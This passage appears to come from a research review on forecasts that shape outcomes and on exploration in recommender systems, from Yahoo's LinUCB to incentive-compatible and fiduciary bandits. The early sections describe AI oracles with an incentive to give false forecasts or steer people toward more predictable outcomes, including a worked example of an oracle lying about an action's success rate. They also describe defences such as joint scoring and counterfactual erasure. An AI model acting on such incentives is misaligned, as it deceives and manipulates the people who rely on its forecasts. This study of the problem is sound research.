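The first term rewards accuracy and is zero when the forecast is true. The second is the gain from making the outcome easier to predict. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence or G is flat at that point. In the example from the previous section, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the true forecast is 0.4. With squared error as the penalty, G′ is −0.2 and f′ is 0.5, so the rate is −0.1 and the oracle gains by lowering its forecast.

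When forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is normally inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the probability of an event depends on the forecast through a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% will be both true and best-scoring. They also simulated 948 random responses to forecasts about five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

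A different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but only for yes-or-no questions where the oracle's influence has a known limit. Even then, the penalty for a mistake has to vary enormously with the true probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for being accurate when the probability is near 2/3, but a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error.

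Even an honest AI may have several true forecasts to choose from. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the scoring rule gives the same score to the 10% forecast, which probably saves the bank, and the 90% forecast, which probably ruins it.

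Repeated retraining can avoid the incentive to change people, though the starting point determines which true forecast it reaches. This fits the finding that systems trained in the ordinary way usually passed the two small tests.

### Making predictors compete

A decision-maker could instead ask an oracle what would happen under each available action, then choose the best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm that shows why this can also fail. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. If the oracle reports both honestly, the decision-maker picks the first, and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the oracle claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the second and never discovers the lie. The oracle's expected score improves to −0.56 because the second action's outcome is more predictable.

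Hudson's solution is to question at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision-maker to a more predictable action then raises all their scores equally, and the subtraction cancels the gain. The decision-maker also believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor gives the false 20% and the other gives the true 50%. The decision-maker takes the first action, and the honest predictor scores −0.69 while the liar scores −0.92. After the subtraction, the honest predictor receives 0.22 and the liar receives −0.22.

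The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The models were trained in a way that let them learn from their effect on the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Competition prevented this and also trained the behaviour out of models that had already learned it.

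That training method deliberately exposed the incentive, but Hudson lists several ways it could appear by accident. Economic competition might select for steering much as population-based training does. A model might also learn to forecast from historical data and begin to steer only after deployment, when it can detect that its forecasts have an influence.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. They accept that its answers would still influence people. If it maximised its long-term accuracy, making the world more predictable might be a good strategy. Even a system that only tried to predict correctly might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling answers.

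Their main defence is to train it on a fixed set of data, so that it can improve its score only by changing its own parameters. Users could also ask about a simulated world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect, and a second system could block answers that would influence an election, for example. Training on fixed data removes the feedback from advice to reward, but Hudson's point about deployment still applies. It also means giving up data on what happened to the people advised, which many advisory systems rely on to improve.

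### Learning only from answers that nobody reads

An older design keeps that contact with new outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it the *counterfactual oracle*, and it works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer an automatic system can later check, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of this "erasure" is small.
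3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer and the answer therefore cannot affect the outcome. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

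Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and the company then earns 7.8 if the forecast is published. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when people did. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training doesn't reward the network for finding it.

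Much like exploration, the remedy for steering thus places a burden on some people so that the system can learn. If erasures happen 1% of the time, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions, and about 1,000 of the people who ask get no answer. They serve as a control group for everyone else. Making erasures rarer would leave fewer people without answers, but the oracle would learn more slowly. The burden is greater for some questions, because learning whether a treatment works requires someone to give it to patients after an erasure, without the oracle's forecast. People who lose an answer also cannot ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might then base its forecast on the effects of the second one's answer.

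Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the system to a short list of safe answers, which people always read. But judging an answer may require trying an alternative too. For example, to find out whether the oracle has picked a good research project, they suggest funding its choice alongside a randomly chosen one and comparing the results.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes what would happen if nobody read the forecast, while someone who has read it wants to know what will happen now that they have. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if reported. The oracle therefore influences her future by choosing which one to report, though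 she asked only for a forecast.

Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The set must be the smallest one that exactly matches the probabilities that could result if people adopted any part of it as their forecast and acted on that. For yes-or-no questions, the answer can be an interval if the outcome's probability rises smoothly with the forecast and announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those that its individual values would cause. The interval then runs from the probability if the oracle gives no answer to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated questioning would reach from that starting point. If the founder's chance without an answer is 40%, she gets a range of 10% to 40%.

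A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives her a range of 10% to 90%, which is fairer to the optimistic cases but provides very little information. Heitzig suggests using such a rule in a 2026 version of Scientist AI, which separates the part that predicts from the part that decides what to release. The proposal is mathematical and leaves a practical problem unsolved. The oracle needs information about how people would react to every possible answer, but it gets outcome data only for the answer it gives.

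### Predictable choices and uncertain ones

As with the back-pain remedies, a reward for accuracy favours predictable choices and a reward for learning favours uncertain ones. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the outcome of the better action has 1 bit of uncertainty and that of the worse action has 0.81 bits, so an adviser rewarded for accuracy would recommend the worse action. An adviser rewarded for learning would recommend a third, untried action, because the success rates of the first two are already known.

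Hiding answers also works poorly against that second incentive. The counterfactual oracle is safe because the answers that earn a reward cannot affect what people do. But designers use a learning reward to influence what people try, so that the system gets data it would otherwise lack.

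## News and video recommenders that explore on live users

News and video platforms routinely steer people's choices to gather informative data, because a new article or video has no record of clicks until somebody sees it.

### Yahoo's front page

In 2009, the main panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one article from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, compared methods of choosing the article for each visitor. Their own method, LinUCB, is an upper confidence bound method that also uses information about the user, which makes it a *contextual bandit* algorithm. Its score for each article is

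xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the visitor, θ is a list of weights that LinUCB estimates from earlier clicks on the article, and A is a matrix summarising which visitors have already seen it. The first term is the estimated chance of a click. The second is the bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. Li and colleagues described each visitor by how closely they matched five groups of people with similar tastes, based on age, gender, location and past activity on Yahoo's sites.

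If every visitor belonged to exactly one group, the bonus would be α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times that group had seen the article. Suppose α is 0.2 and one article has 600 clicks from 9,999 views. Its estimate is 0.06 and its bonus is 0.002, for a score of 0.062. A newer article has one click from 24 views. Its estimate and bonus are both 0.04, for a score of 0.08, so LinUCB shows it first. If nobody in the group clicks on it again, LinUCB stops showing it after 11 more views. Li and colleagues point out that the score can also be read as a trade-off between expected clicks and reducing uncertainty, much like the back-pain adviser with a bonus for information.

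To get data for the comparison, Yahoo took a random sample of page views in May 2009 and showed each of those visitors a random article from the pool. The test week produced about 36 million such views. The researchers replayed the log. If the algorithm they were testing picked the article the visitor had seen, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped that view. Because the original choices were random, this gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have done with live visitors, provided one visitor's behaviour does not affect another's.

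They also simulated a common arrangement in which the algorithm explores on a "learning" group of visitors and shows the rest whichever article currently looks best. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles.

| Method | Learning group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ignoring who the visitor is | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| LinUCB | 1.65 | 1.80 |

Outside the learning group, visitors clicked 12.5% more under LinUCB than under epsilon-greedy. Visitors in the learning group clicked 17% less than the others under epsilon-greedy and 8% less under LinUCB. The people who saw random articles in May 2009 clicked less than either group, although editors had chosen every article in the pool.

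### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

A company would normally measure the value of exploration with an A/B test, which compares a random group of users on the new system with a group that keeps the old one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* why this fails. Suppose the exploring group discovers an excellent new cooking video. Its likes go into the data both systems learn from, so the old system starts recommending it too. Both groups benefit, but only the exploring group had to watch the bad videos. Ordinary tests of exploration therefore often find no change in engagement, or a loss, though the paper doesn't give a figure for the loss.

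Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind studied a short-video platform with billions of users. They split both the users and the videos into groups, keeping each creator's videos together, and showed each group of users only the videos assigned to it. The shares were equal, so that 5% of users explored 5% of the videos. If those users had explored the whole collection, they would have spread their attention too thinly to change much.

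The control group had the usual system, with no deliberate exploration. The other group had the same system, except that it reserved some slots for videos that were new or had received little attention. It filled these slots with videos similar to those the user had watched before. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots and had to compete with all other videos. Su and colleagues counted only what happened after that point, so a video could not do well in their measure just because the system had promoted it.

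| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Increase in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase of around 50% at every level over three months suggests that exploration found future hits as well as modest successes. The gap in the seven-day counts also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group made more videos that found an audience. Since users have limited time, these videos presumably drew some of their audience away from videos that were already popular.

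### The cost of the experiment itself

Separating users and videos also affects the people in the experiment. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap in *The Price of Isolation*. They gave every group the same recommender, so any difference came from the separation. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers. One could see new and little-seen posts from 70% of creators, and the other from only 10%. The group with fewer creators spent 12.3% less time on such posts and watched 19.0% fewer of them to the end. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the drops were 29.8% and 41.8%.

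These losses apply only to new and little-seen posts. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, and viewing of established content rose slightly. The losses probably occurred because a smaller collection contains fewer posts that suit any given viewer very well.

Both groups in the Google experiment had the same restriction, so comparing them should cancel out most of this loss. But the test platform had a much smaller choice of videos than the real one, so a full launch may produce larger or smaller increases than those in the table.

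### Does a larger choice of videos satisfy users?

Creators benefit when more videos find an audience, but viewers may not be happier. To test whether they are, Su and colleagues hid a random share of the videos from some users for four weeks. Each user lost a different set, and the system considered extra candidates to replace the hidden videos. The researchers counted "satisfied daily active users", meaning people who used the platform that day and had interactions that a model based on satisfaction surveys predicted they would like. That number fell, and the decline grew over time. It was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of videos that found an audience.

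From this, Su and colleagues infer that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by increasing the number of such videos. But their experiment removed videos instead of adding them. Hiding videos at random removes some that users would have loved, whereas the next video that exploration adds may be only as good as what they already have. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit may level off.

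In a similar test at Snap, Shen and colleagues found that hiding a random 10% of content from each viewer reduced viewing time by 1.2% (±0.7 percentage points), while hiding 5% had no detectable effect. So on a platform with plenty of content, offering moderately more may make only a small difference to viewing time.

Su and colleagues have more direct evidence from another experiment, on the data that exploration produces. They trained one model on data from users whose recommender explored and another on data from users whose recommender did not. They then used each model to serve a new group of users, without exploration. Satisfaction was higher among users whose model had been trained on other people's exploration data, and the advantage grew over three months.

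### Adding uncertainty to a ranking model

Reserved slots are a blunt way to explore, because they set aside the same space however much the system already knows. Su and colleagues also tested a *neural linear bandit*, which adds an estimate of uncertainty to an existing ranking model. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network converts each pair of a user and a video into a list of 128 numbers, φ, and uses a weighted sum of them to predict whether the user will finish the video.
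2. The system keeps a matrix Σ that summarises all the pairs in its training data. The variance of its prediction for a new pair is σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where σ² is a constant. This is large if the data contain few similar pairs.
3. For each candidate video, the system draws a random score from a normal distribution with the network's usual prediction as its mean and this variance.
4. It ranks the videos by their random scores.

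The variance has the same form as the expression under the square root in LinUCB, apart from the constant. LinUCB adds a fixed bonus for uncertainty, while the neural linear bandit uses Thompson sampling.

For example, suppose the network predicts a 62% chance that a user will finish a familiar video and a 50% chance for a new one. On the scale the system uses for its random draws, these correspond to 0.5 and 0. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the familiar video and 0.6 for the new one, the new video ranks higher about 21% of the time. If it were 0.1 for both, the new video would almost never rank higher.

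Recalculating Σ⁻¹ after every interaction would be too slow, so the system does it once per training run. It estimated higher uncertainty for newer and less popular videos, but its estimates hardly depended on how active a user was. The exploration therefore mostly gathered information about videos rather than new users.

In a six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, the new ranking increased positive interactions with videos less than an hour old by 1.5%, and with videos up to three days old by 2.6%. Users also interacted positively with 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. Both groups shared the same collection of videos, so a larger collection cannot explain the gain. Su and colleagues suggest that users found new interests and that people on this service like fresh videos. Exploration therefore does not always involve a short-term loss, at least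 when a good ranking model limits it to plausible options.

When the videos were split as well, the number reaching 100 interactions within a week rose by 5.3%, and the number reaching 1,000 rose by 5.7%. Reserved slots, which guarantee new videos some exposure, produced far larger increases.

### How platforms explore now

Many platforms use simpler methods. Che and McInerney, with colleagues at Netflix, explain that random exploration is easy to build and works with any machine-learning model, because the model only has to learn from the resulting data. Besides epsilon-greedy, platforms commonly use *explore-then-commit*, which shows random items for an initial period and then stops. Platforms may also need a minimum amount of random data for reliable statistics, as in the Yahoo replay.

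The theoretical advantages of more sophisticated methods can disappear in practice. Theory usually assumes that an algorithm learns after every interaction, but real platforms often update their models once a day. In simulations of short periods with daily updates, Che and McInerney found that random exploration at a well-chosen rate could outperform Thompson sampling.

According to Che and McInerney, platforms often set the exploration rate by guesswork or precedent. They propose calculating, before each update, the rates that would minimise expected regret over the remaining period. These rates depend heavily on traffic. If a new film attracts a million visitors on its first day and 100,000 on its second, exploring on 1% of traffic on the first day produces as many random trials as 10% on the second.

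Spotify uses an exploration rate of 1.5% to learn what mixture of music and podcasts to put on a user's home page. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, found that random mixtures were often too far from what people wanted. Trying mixtures close to a user's past listening produced more successes to learn from and a better model. In a live test, the finished system increased total listening time by 1.3% over one based on the user's last 90 days, and Spotify deployed it in March 2025. The test measured the whole system, so it does not show how much the exploration contributed.

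The gaming platform Roblox explored too much when choosing thumbnails, the pictures that advertise games. Its system used Thompson sampling, which draws a random success rate for each thumbnail from its current estimate and shows the one with the highest draw. For a new thumbnail, the system treated every success rate as equally likely. If the best existing thumbnail is known to succeed 5% of the time, the new one's draw will be higher 95% of the time, so the new thumbnail gets nearly all the traffic until the next update, which may be hours away. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) instead sets the starting estimate so that a new thumbnail beats the current best with a chosen probability.

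Roblox tested probabilities of 3% and 10% over 20 days against the old system, which also discarded all its past data whenever a developer added a thumbnail. Under the old system, 64.1% of views went to thumbnails that did not end up winning. That share fell to 52.1% with the 3% setting and 50.6% with the 10% setting, and new thumbnails won about 72% of the time with both. Roblox chose 10%, partly because it settled on a winner faster in complicated cases and partly because game developers could barely see 3% on their traffic charts and felt that their new thumbnails were not getting a fair trial.

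LinUCB is also still in use. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Target used it to choose seven of 18 possible rows of product recommendations and put them in order. Most of the exploration happened in the first three days. Over almost two weeks, the click rate on the website was 4.9% higher than with a fixed order.

Other platforms try to limit how much exploration worsens recommendations by choosing more carefully what to show and to whom. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) describes a short-video system that looks for the most suitable audience for each new video. *NEXT* (2026) adds suggestions from a model that reasons about video content. In live tests on a platform with about 100 million users, it raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%. Tests on old data would have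 been misleading here, because a system can score well on them by repeating what people already watched.

Exploration is harder in short-lived services, because users may leave before it produces any benefit. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a 25-day university quiz campaign with 713 participants, using data from earlier participants to give the algorithm a better starting point for each new one.

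### How much exploration people tolerate

Clicks and watch time do not measure whether people notice or mind exploration. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked more than 600 people to choose a film from a fictional streaming service. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* explains that participants could save films to a shortlist, and that a panel of five recommendations changed in response. The researchers filled zero to five of the places with random films. They chose random films to find out how much harm exploration could do at worst.

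One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With more random films, all three ratings fell significantly. People also clicked on and saved far fewer of the recommended films, so heavy exploration gave the system less to learn from. These results are encouraging for platforms that explore at rates of a few percent, but the participants made one choice in a hypothetical setting, so the study cannot show whether small annoyances add up over months of use.

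The participants also did not know which films were exploratory. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) describes this as the usual practice, in effect disguising exploratory items as recommendations. Kim asked 94 online workers to choose films with two versions of a recommender. One mixed the exploratory films into the recommendations, and the other put them in a separate, labelled list. People gave significantly more feedback on the exploratory films when they were labelled. They also rated the labelled version higher for trust, transparency and satisfaction, so hiding the exploration seems to bring the platform no advantage, at least for films.

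### When an unfamiliar video counts as steering

Showing someone an unfamiliar video to see how they react is a form of steering, because it changes what they watch in order to gather data. This usually matters little to one viewer, who may enjoy the video and can skip it within seconds if they don't. The combined effect across viewers is larger. In the Google experiment, exploration changed which videos became popular and how much their creators produced. When the items are news reports, the same process can affect which stories the public hears about.

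The harm from exploring also depends on what a bad recommendation does to the person who follows it. Suppose a system makes a million recommendations and explores on 1.5% of them, or 15,000. If each of these wastes ten seconds of someone's time, the total loss is about 42 hours, spread over thousands of people. If each one instead replaces a back-pain remedy that works 60% of the time with one that works 50% of the time, 1,500 fewer people get relief on average, not counting any benefit to later patients.

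Someone choosing a remedy or a job also can't try it for ten seconds first, and may not be able to undo the choice. The finding that people tolerate one or two random films out of five depends on the other three or four being good. A chatbot that recommends a single course of action doesn't show such alternatives, so when it explores, the user sees only the exploratory option.

This makes the label more important as the stakes rise. A film viewer loses almost nothing by ignoring the exploratory list or by trying it out of curiosity. But a patient who learns that an adviser picked a remedy partly to gather data has a good reason to ask for the other remedy.

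## How a recommender can get self-interested people to explore

A video platform can show its users an unfamiliar item, but a navigation app or a medical adviser can only recommend an unfamiliar option, and people may prefer to let others try it first. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, asked how such a system could get people to try options that look worse. In their model, people arrive one at a time, choose once between two options and leave.

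Publishing every result does not get people to explore, because once the first option has done better than the second is expected to do, nobody has a reason to try the second. Kremer and colleagues mention an Israeli court order that made the government reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The differences were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations virtually stopped in Israel. Publishing nothing also fails, because everyone then picks whichever option looked better at the start.

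In their solution, the system sees all the results but tells each person only which option to choose. Its recommendations are *incentive compatible* if a person who understands the system still does best by following them.

### Hiding the experiment among useful recommendations

Suppose option 1 pays 0.8 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an expected payoff of 0.48. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an expected payoff of 0.4. Each option pays everyone the same amount, but nobody knows that amount until someone tries the option. People know these probabilities, their place in the queue and the system's policy, but not the earlier results.

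The first person takes option 1. The system then has two rules for the second person:

- If option 1 paid nothing, recommend option 2.
- If option 1 paid 0.8, recommend option 2 with probability q, and otherwise recommend option 1.

A recommendation of option 1 is easy to accept, since it reveals that option 1 paid 0.8. A recommendation of option 2 could mean either of two things. With probability 0.4, option 1 has failed and the advice is good. With probability 0.6q, option 1 has done well and the system is exploring. To someone who hears "option 2", the expected payoff of option 1 is therefore

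0.8 × 0.6q / (0.4 + 0.6q)

Nobody has tried option 2, so its expected payoff is still 0.4. The second person does best by complying if option 1's expected payoff is no higher than that:

0.48q ≤ 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6q)

0.24q ≤ 0.16

q ≤ 2/3

At this limit, the second person tries option 2 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. If the system published the first result, the probability would be 0.4. Slivkins (2024) proves in *Exploration and Persuasion* that no other kind of message could raise this probability above 0.8. The second person is indifferent when q is exactly 2/3, so the system must set q slightly lower if indifferent people choose option 1.

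There is a 20% chance that nobody has tried option 2 when the third person arrives. In that case, the system can always recommend it. The possibility of being the first to try it lowers the third person's expected reward by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. But there is also a 32% chance that option 2 has already yielded a reward of 1, and learning this raises their expected reward by 0.192. The third person therefore follows the recommendation, and everyone after that gets the better option.

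| Person | Expected payoff without the system | If the system publishes all results | With hidden exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.592 |
| 4 and later | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.688 |

Compared with publishing the results, hidden exploration leaves the second and third people worse off by a combined 0.208 and each later person better off by 0.048. The total gain exceeds the total loss once the eighth person has chosen.

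Mansour and colleagues regard incentive compatibility as a guarantee of fairness, because nobody expects to do worse by following the system's recommendation than by ignoring it. This is true of the second person before the system has the first result. But if the system has recorded a reward of 0.8 for option 1, anyone it sends to option 2 is giving up 0.8 for an expected 0.4. The second person follows the recommendation only because they can't tell whether they are in this situation.

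### How far the method extends

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy of this kind uses a series of thresholds. If option 1 did badly, the second person tries option 2. The better option 1 did, the longer the system must wait before it can persuade someone to try option 2. Only a limited number of people have to take part in this search, however long the queue is, so the average loss per person shrinks towards zero as the queue grows.

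People are also easier to persuade if they don't know their place in the queue. A driver, for example, might know only whether it is before, during or after rush hour. Someone with no idea of their place would want whatever policy is best for the average person, which is also the system's goal. But this gives people a reason to try to find out their place.

No policy based on recommendations alone can get rational people to try option 2 if option 1 can never look worse than it. In the back-pain example, everyone knows that remedy A succeeds more often than the untried remedy B is expected to. The first patient told to take B would know that the system had no evidence in B's favour, and would take A.

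### Does Waze explore like this?

Kremer and colleagues use the navigation app Waze as a main example. They cite a recorded talk in which its president and cofounder acknowledged that Waze sometimes recommends routes because it lacks information about them. They add that Waze must be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) also write that navigation systems explore occasionally, but they say this to motivate their model and present no data.

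Other descriptions of Waze do not mention deliberate exploration. A Waze help page says the app collects data on every road people drive with it open and uses the data to compare routes. Waze's *Routing server*, a guide based on observation, speculation and some information from staff, warns that Waze might never learn that a new route is better if everyone follows the app's directions and nobody drives it. The guide encourages drivers to use their own judgement partly for this reason. According to the guide, Waze adds a five-second penalty for each junction on a newly created road until people have driven there. This makes untested roads less likely to be recommended, whereas a UCB algorithm would give them a bonus.

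The guide is partly out of date, and Waze does not publish its algorithm. The cofounder's remark is reasonable evidence that Waze has sometimes used its drivers to explore, but it does not show how often, or whether Waze limits exploration so that a fully informed driver would still follow its recommendations.

### Making any bandit algorithm incentive compatible

The example has two options with fixed payoffs. Mansour and colleagues extend the idea to many options whose results vary from person to person, and show how to convert any bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one. Slivkins gives a simple version for two options:

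1. Recommend option 1 to the first few people, to collect some results.
2. For each later person, explore with a small probability ε by recommending whatever the original bandit algorithm picks.
3. Otherwise, recommend the option that looks best on the results of the initial and exploratory trials.

Nobody can tell whether their own recommendation came from step 2 or step 3. If ε is small enough, it probably came from step 3, so following it makes sense. To find a safe value, let G be the amount by which option 2 is expected to beat option 1, given the results from step 1. Slivkins proves that people will comply if

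ε < ⅓ × E[G if G is positive, and 0 otherwise]

In the worked example, option 1 fails with probability 0.4, and G is 0.4 when it does. The average is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the system can explore on about 5% of recommendations. The example itself would allow much more exploration, but the rule is stricter because it has to work for every bandit algorithm.

This method learns more slowly than an algorithm that can choose for everyone. The recommendations in step 3 are on average at least as good as exploratory ones made at the same point, so total regret is at most 1/ε times the regret from exploring, plus the regret from the initial trials. Suppose the original algorithm has a regret of √N after N recommendations. With a million people and ε at 5.3%, it makes about 53,000 recommendations and has a regret of 231. Multiplying by 1/ε gives a limit of about 4,300, excluding the initial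 trials, compared with 1,000 if the algorithm could choose for everyone.

Regret still grows with √T, where T is the number of people. Mansour and colleagues also design a specific algorithm that achieves this rate. The earlier method of Kremer and colleagues for variable results had regret of order T^(2/3). But the extra regret depends on people's initial beliefs. It can be arbitrarily large if option 2 looks very unpromising, and in some cases it grows exponentially with the number of options. Mansour and colleagues suspect this is unavoidable.

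*Bayesian Exploration* (2016) extends the approach to people who arrive together and affect one another's results, such as drivers on the same road. Some options may be impossible to explore here, so the method identifies and explores all the options that people could be persuaded to try.

The conversion works whatever the original algorithm is trying to learn. Mansour and colleagues give the example of a planner who wants to identify the worst options, perhaps to have them banned. People would then test bad options in detail, and each person would still be right to comply given what they knew. The planner could also be a shop that prefers to sell expensive products. Incentive compatibility therefore limits how much a system can exploit people's trust, but it does not require the system to explore for their benefit.

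### Would real people comply?

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Shared beliefs.** The system knows what people believe about the options before they get its advice.
- **Rational choice.** People update those beliefs correctly and care only about their own expected payoff.
- **Commitment.** The system follows its stated policy, and people trust it to do so or can check.
- **Control of information.** People learn about earlier results only from the system.

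Small errors in the first assumption can matter. If the second person in the example believes that option 1 pays 0.8 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, the highest acceptable q falls from 67% to 43%. That person would refuse the recommendation of a system that explored at the higher rate. Mansour and colleagues' algorithm needs only rough knowledge of people's beliefs, and allows those beliefs to differ within limits.

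People also get information from sources other than the recommender. For example, a driver who hears a traffic report on the radio may ignore an exploratory suggestion, as Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) note in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*. They analyse a case much like the worked example, except that each person has a 50% chance of privately knowing all the earlier results. If option 1 has done well, anyone who knows this will refuse option 2. The system can't tell who knows, so it can't make an exploratory recommendation that everyone would follow. They prove that the system can still learn in this case by sending other kinds of message and letting people choose any reasonable option, although in other cases no policy works.

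The model also assumes that each person chooses only once. A commuter who uses the same app every day sees the results of many of its suggestions, and would eventually notice if some were experiments.

All of these papers are theoretical, and none tests the method on real users. Slivkins lists several ways people might depart from the model. For example, they may dislike being singled out for exploration or be reluctant to follow advice without supporting evidence. In the model, a bare recommendation works as well as any explanation. But some drivers interviewed for *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) valued Waze because they could see other drivers' reports confirming its traffic data. Slivkins describes one response, which is to show each person a selected set of past results. The designer then has to make assumptions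 only about how people react to data, not about how they reason about the system's policy.

The evidence that people follow advice is stronger than the evidence that they follow it for the reasons in the model. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, though they had no exploration policy to evaluate. If people comply out of habit or general trust, a system can explore more than the model allows. In the example, it could send the second person to option 2 every time, which would lower that person's expected payoff to 0.4, less than they would get without the system. The limit of 2/3 protects only people who would refuse the advice if the system exceeded that limit, unless the operator chooses to respect it anyway.

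### Fiduciary bandits

Bahar and colleagues object that users could see even incentive-compatible exploration as a "betrayal of trust", because the system gives some of them advice that it has every reason to think will leave them worse off. They borrow the idea of a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in a client's interest, and compare three possible rules:

| Rule | What the system may recommend |
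|---|---|
| Full fiduciary duty | Only the option that looks best on everything the system knows |
| Strict guarantee | Any option that it expects to do at least as well as the user's default |
| Average guarantee | A random draw among options, if the draw as a whole is expected to do at least as well as the default |

The default is the option the user would choose without the system, which is option 1 in the worked example. If option 1's payoff was 0, all three rules allow the system to recommend option 2. If it was 0.8, all three forbid this, because option 2 has an expected payoff of only 0.4 and there is no other untried option to combine it with. The rules therefore ban the recommendations that the bound of 2/3 was meant to permit. Expected payoffs are the same as when the system publishes all results, so from the fourth person onwards each user's expected payoff is 0.64 instead of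 0.688. In 24% of cases, option 2 is better and nobody finds out.

Their main algorithm uses the average guarantee, which allows more learning when there are at least three options. In their example, the payoffs are whole numbers, with every value equally likely within these ranges:

| Option | Range of payoffs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 0 to 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 to 10 | 5 |

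If option 1 pays more than 10, the system can't explore at all. If it pays 5 or less, the system can try both of the others. Suppose it pays 8. The system can recommend option 2 but can't recommend option 3 by itself. But it can choose option 2 with probability 0.6 and option 3 with probability 0.4, since the expected payoff is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

The order of the trials affects how many options the system can explore. If the random draw picks option 3 and it does badly, the system can still try option 2 afterwards. If option 2 goes first and gives a reward of 8 or less, no remaining option can offset option 3's low expected reward, and the system has to stop exploring. The algorithm therefore calculates in advance which random draws give the best expected long-run result.

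Once the system finds an option better than the default, it can use the surplus to offset the expected loss from exploring further. Suppose option 2 gives a reward of 9. The system can then recommend option 3 with probability 1/4 and option 2 with probability 3/4, because the expected reward is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 9 = 8, the same as the default. It takes an average of four people to get one trial of option 3. After that, everyone gets the best option the system has found.

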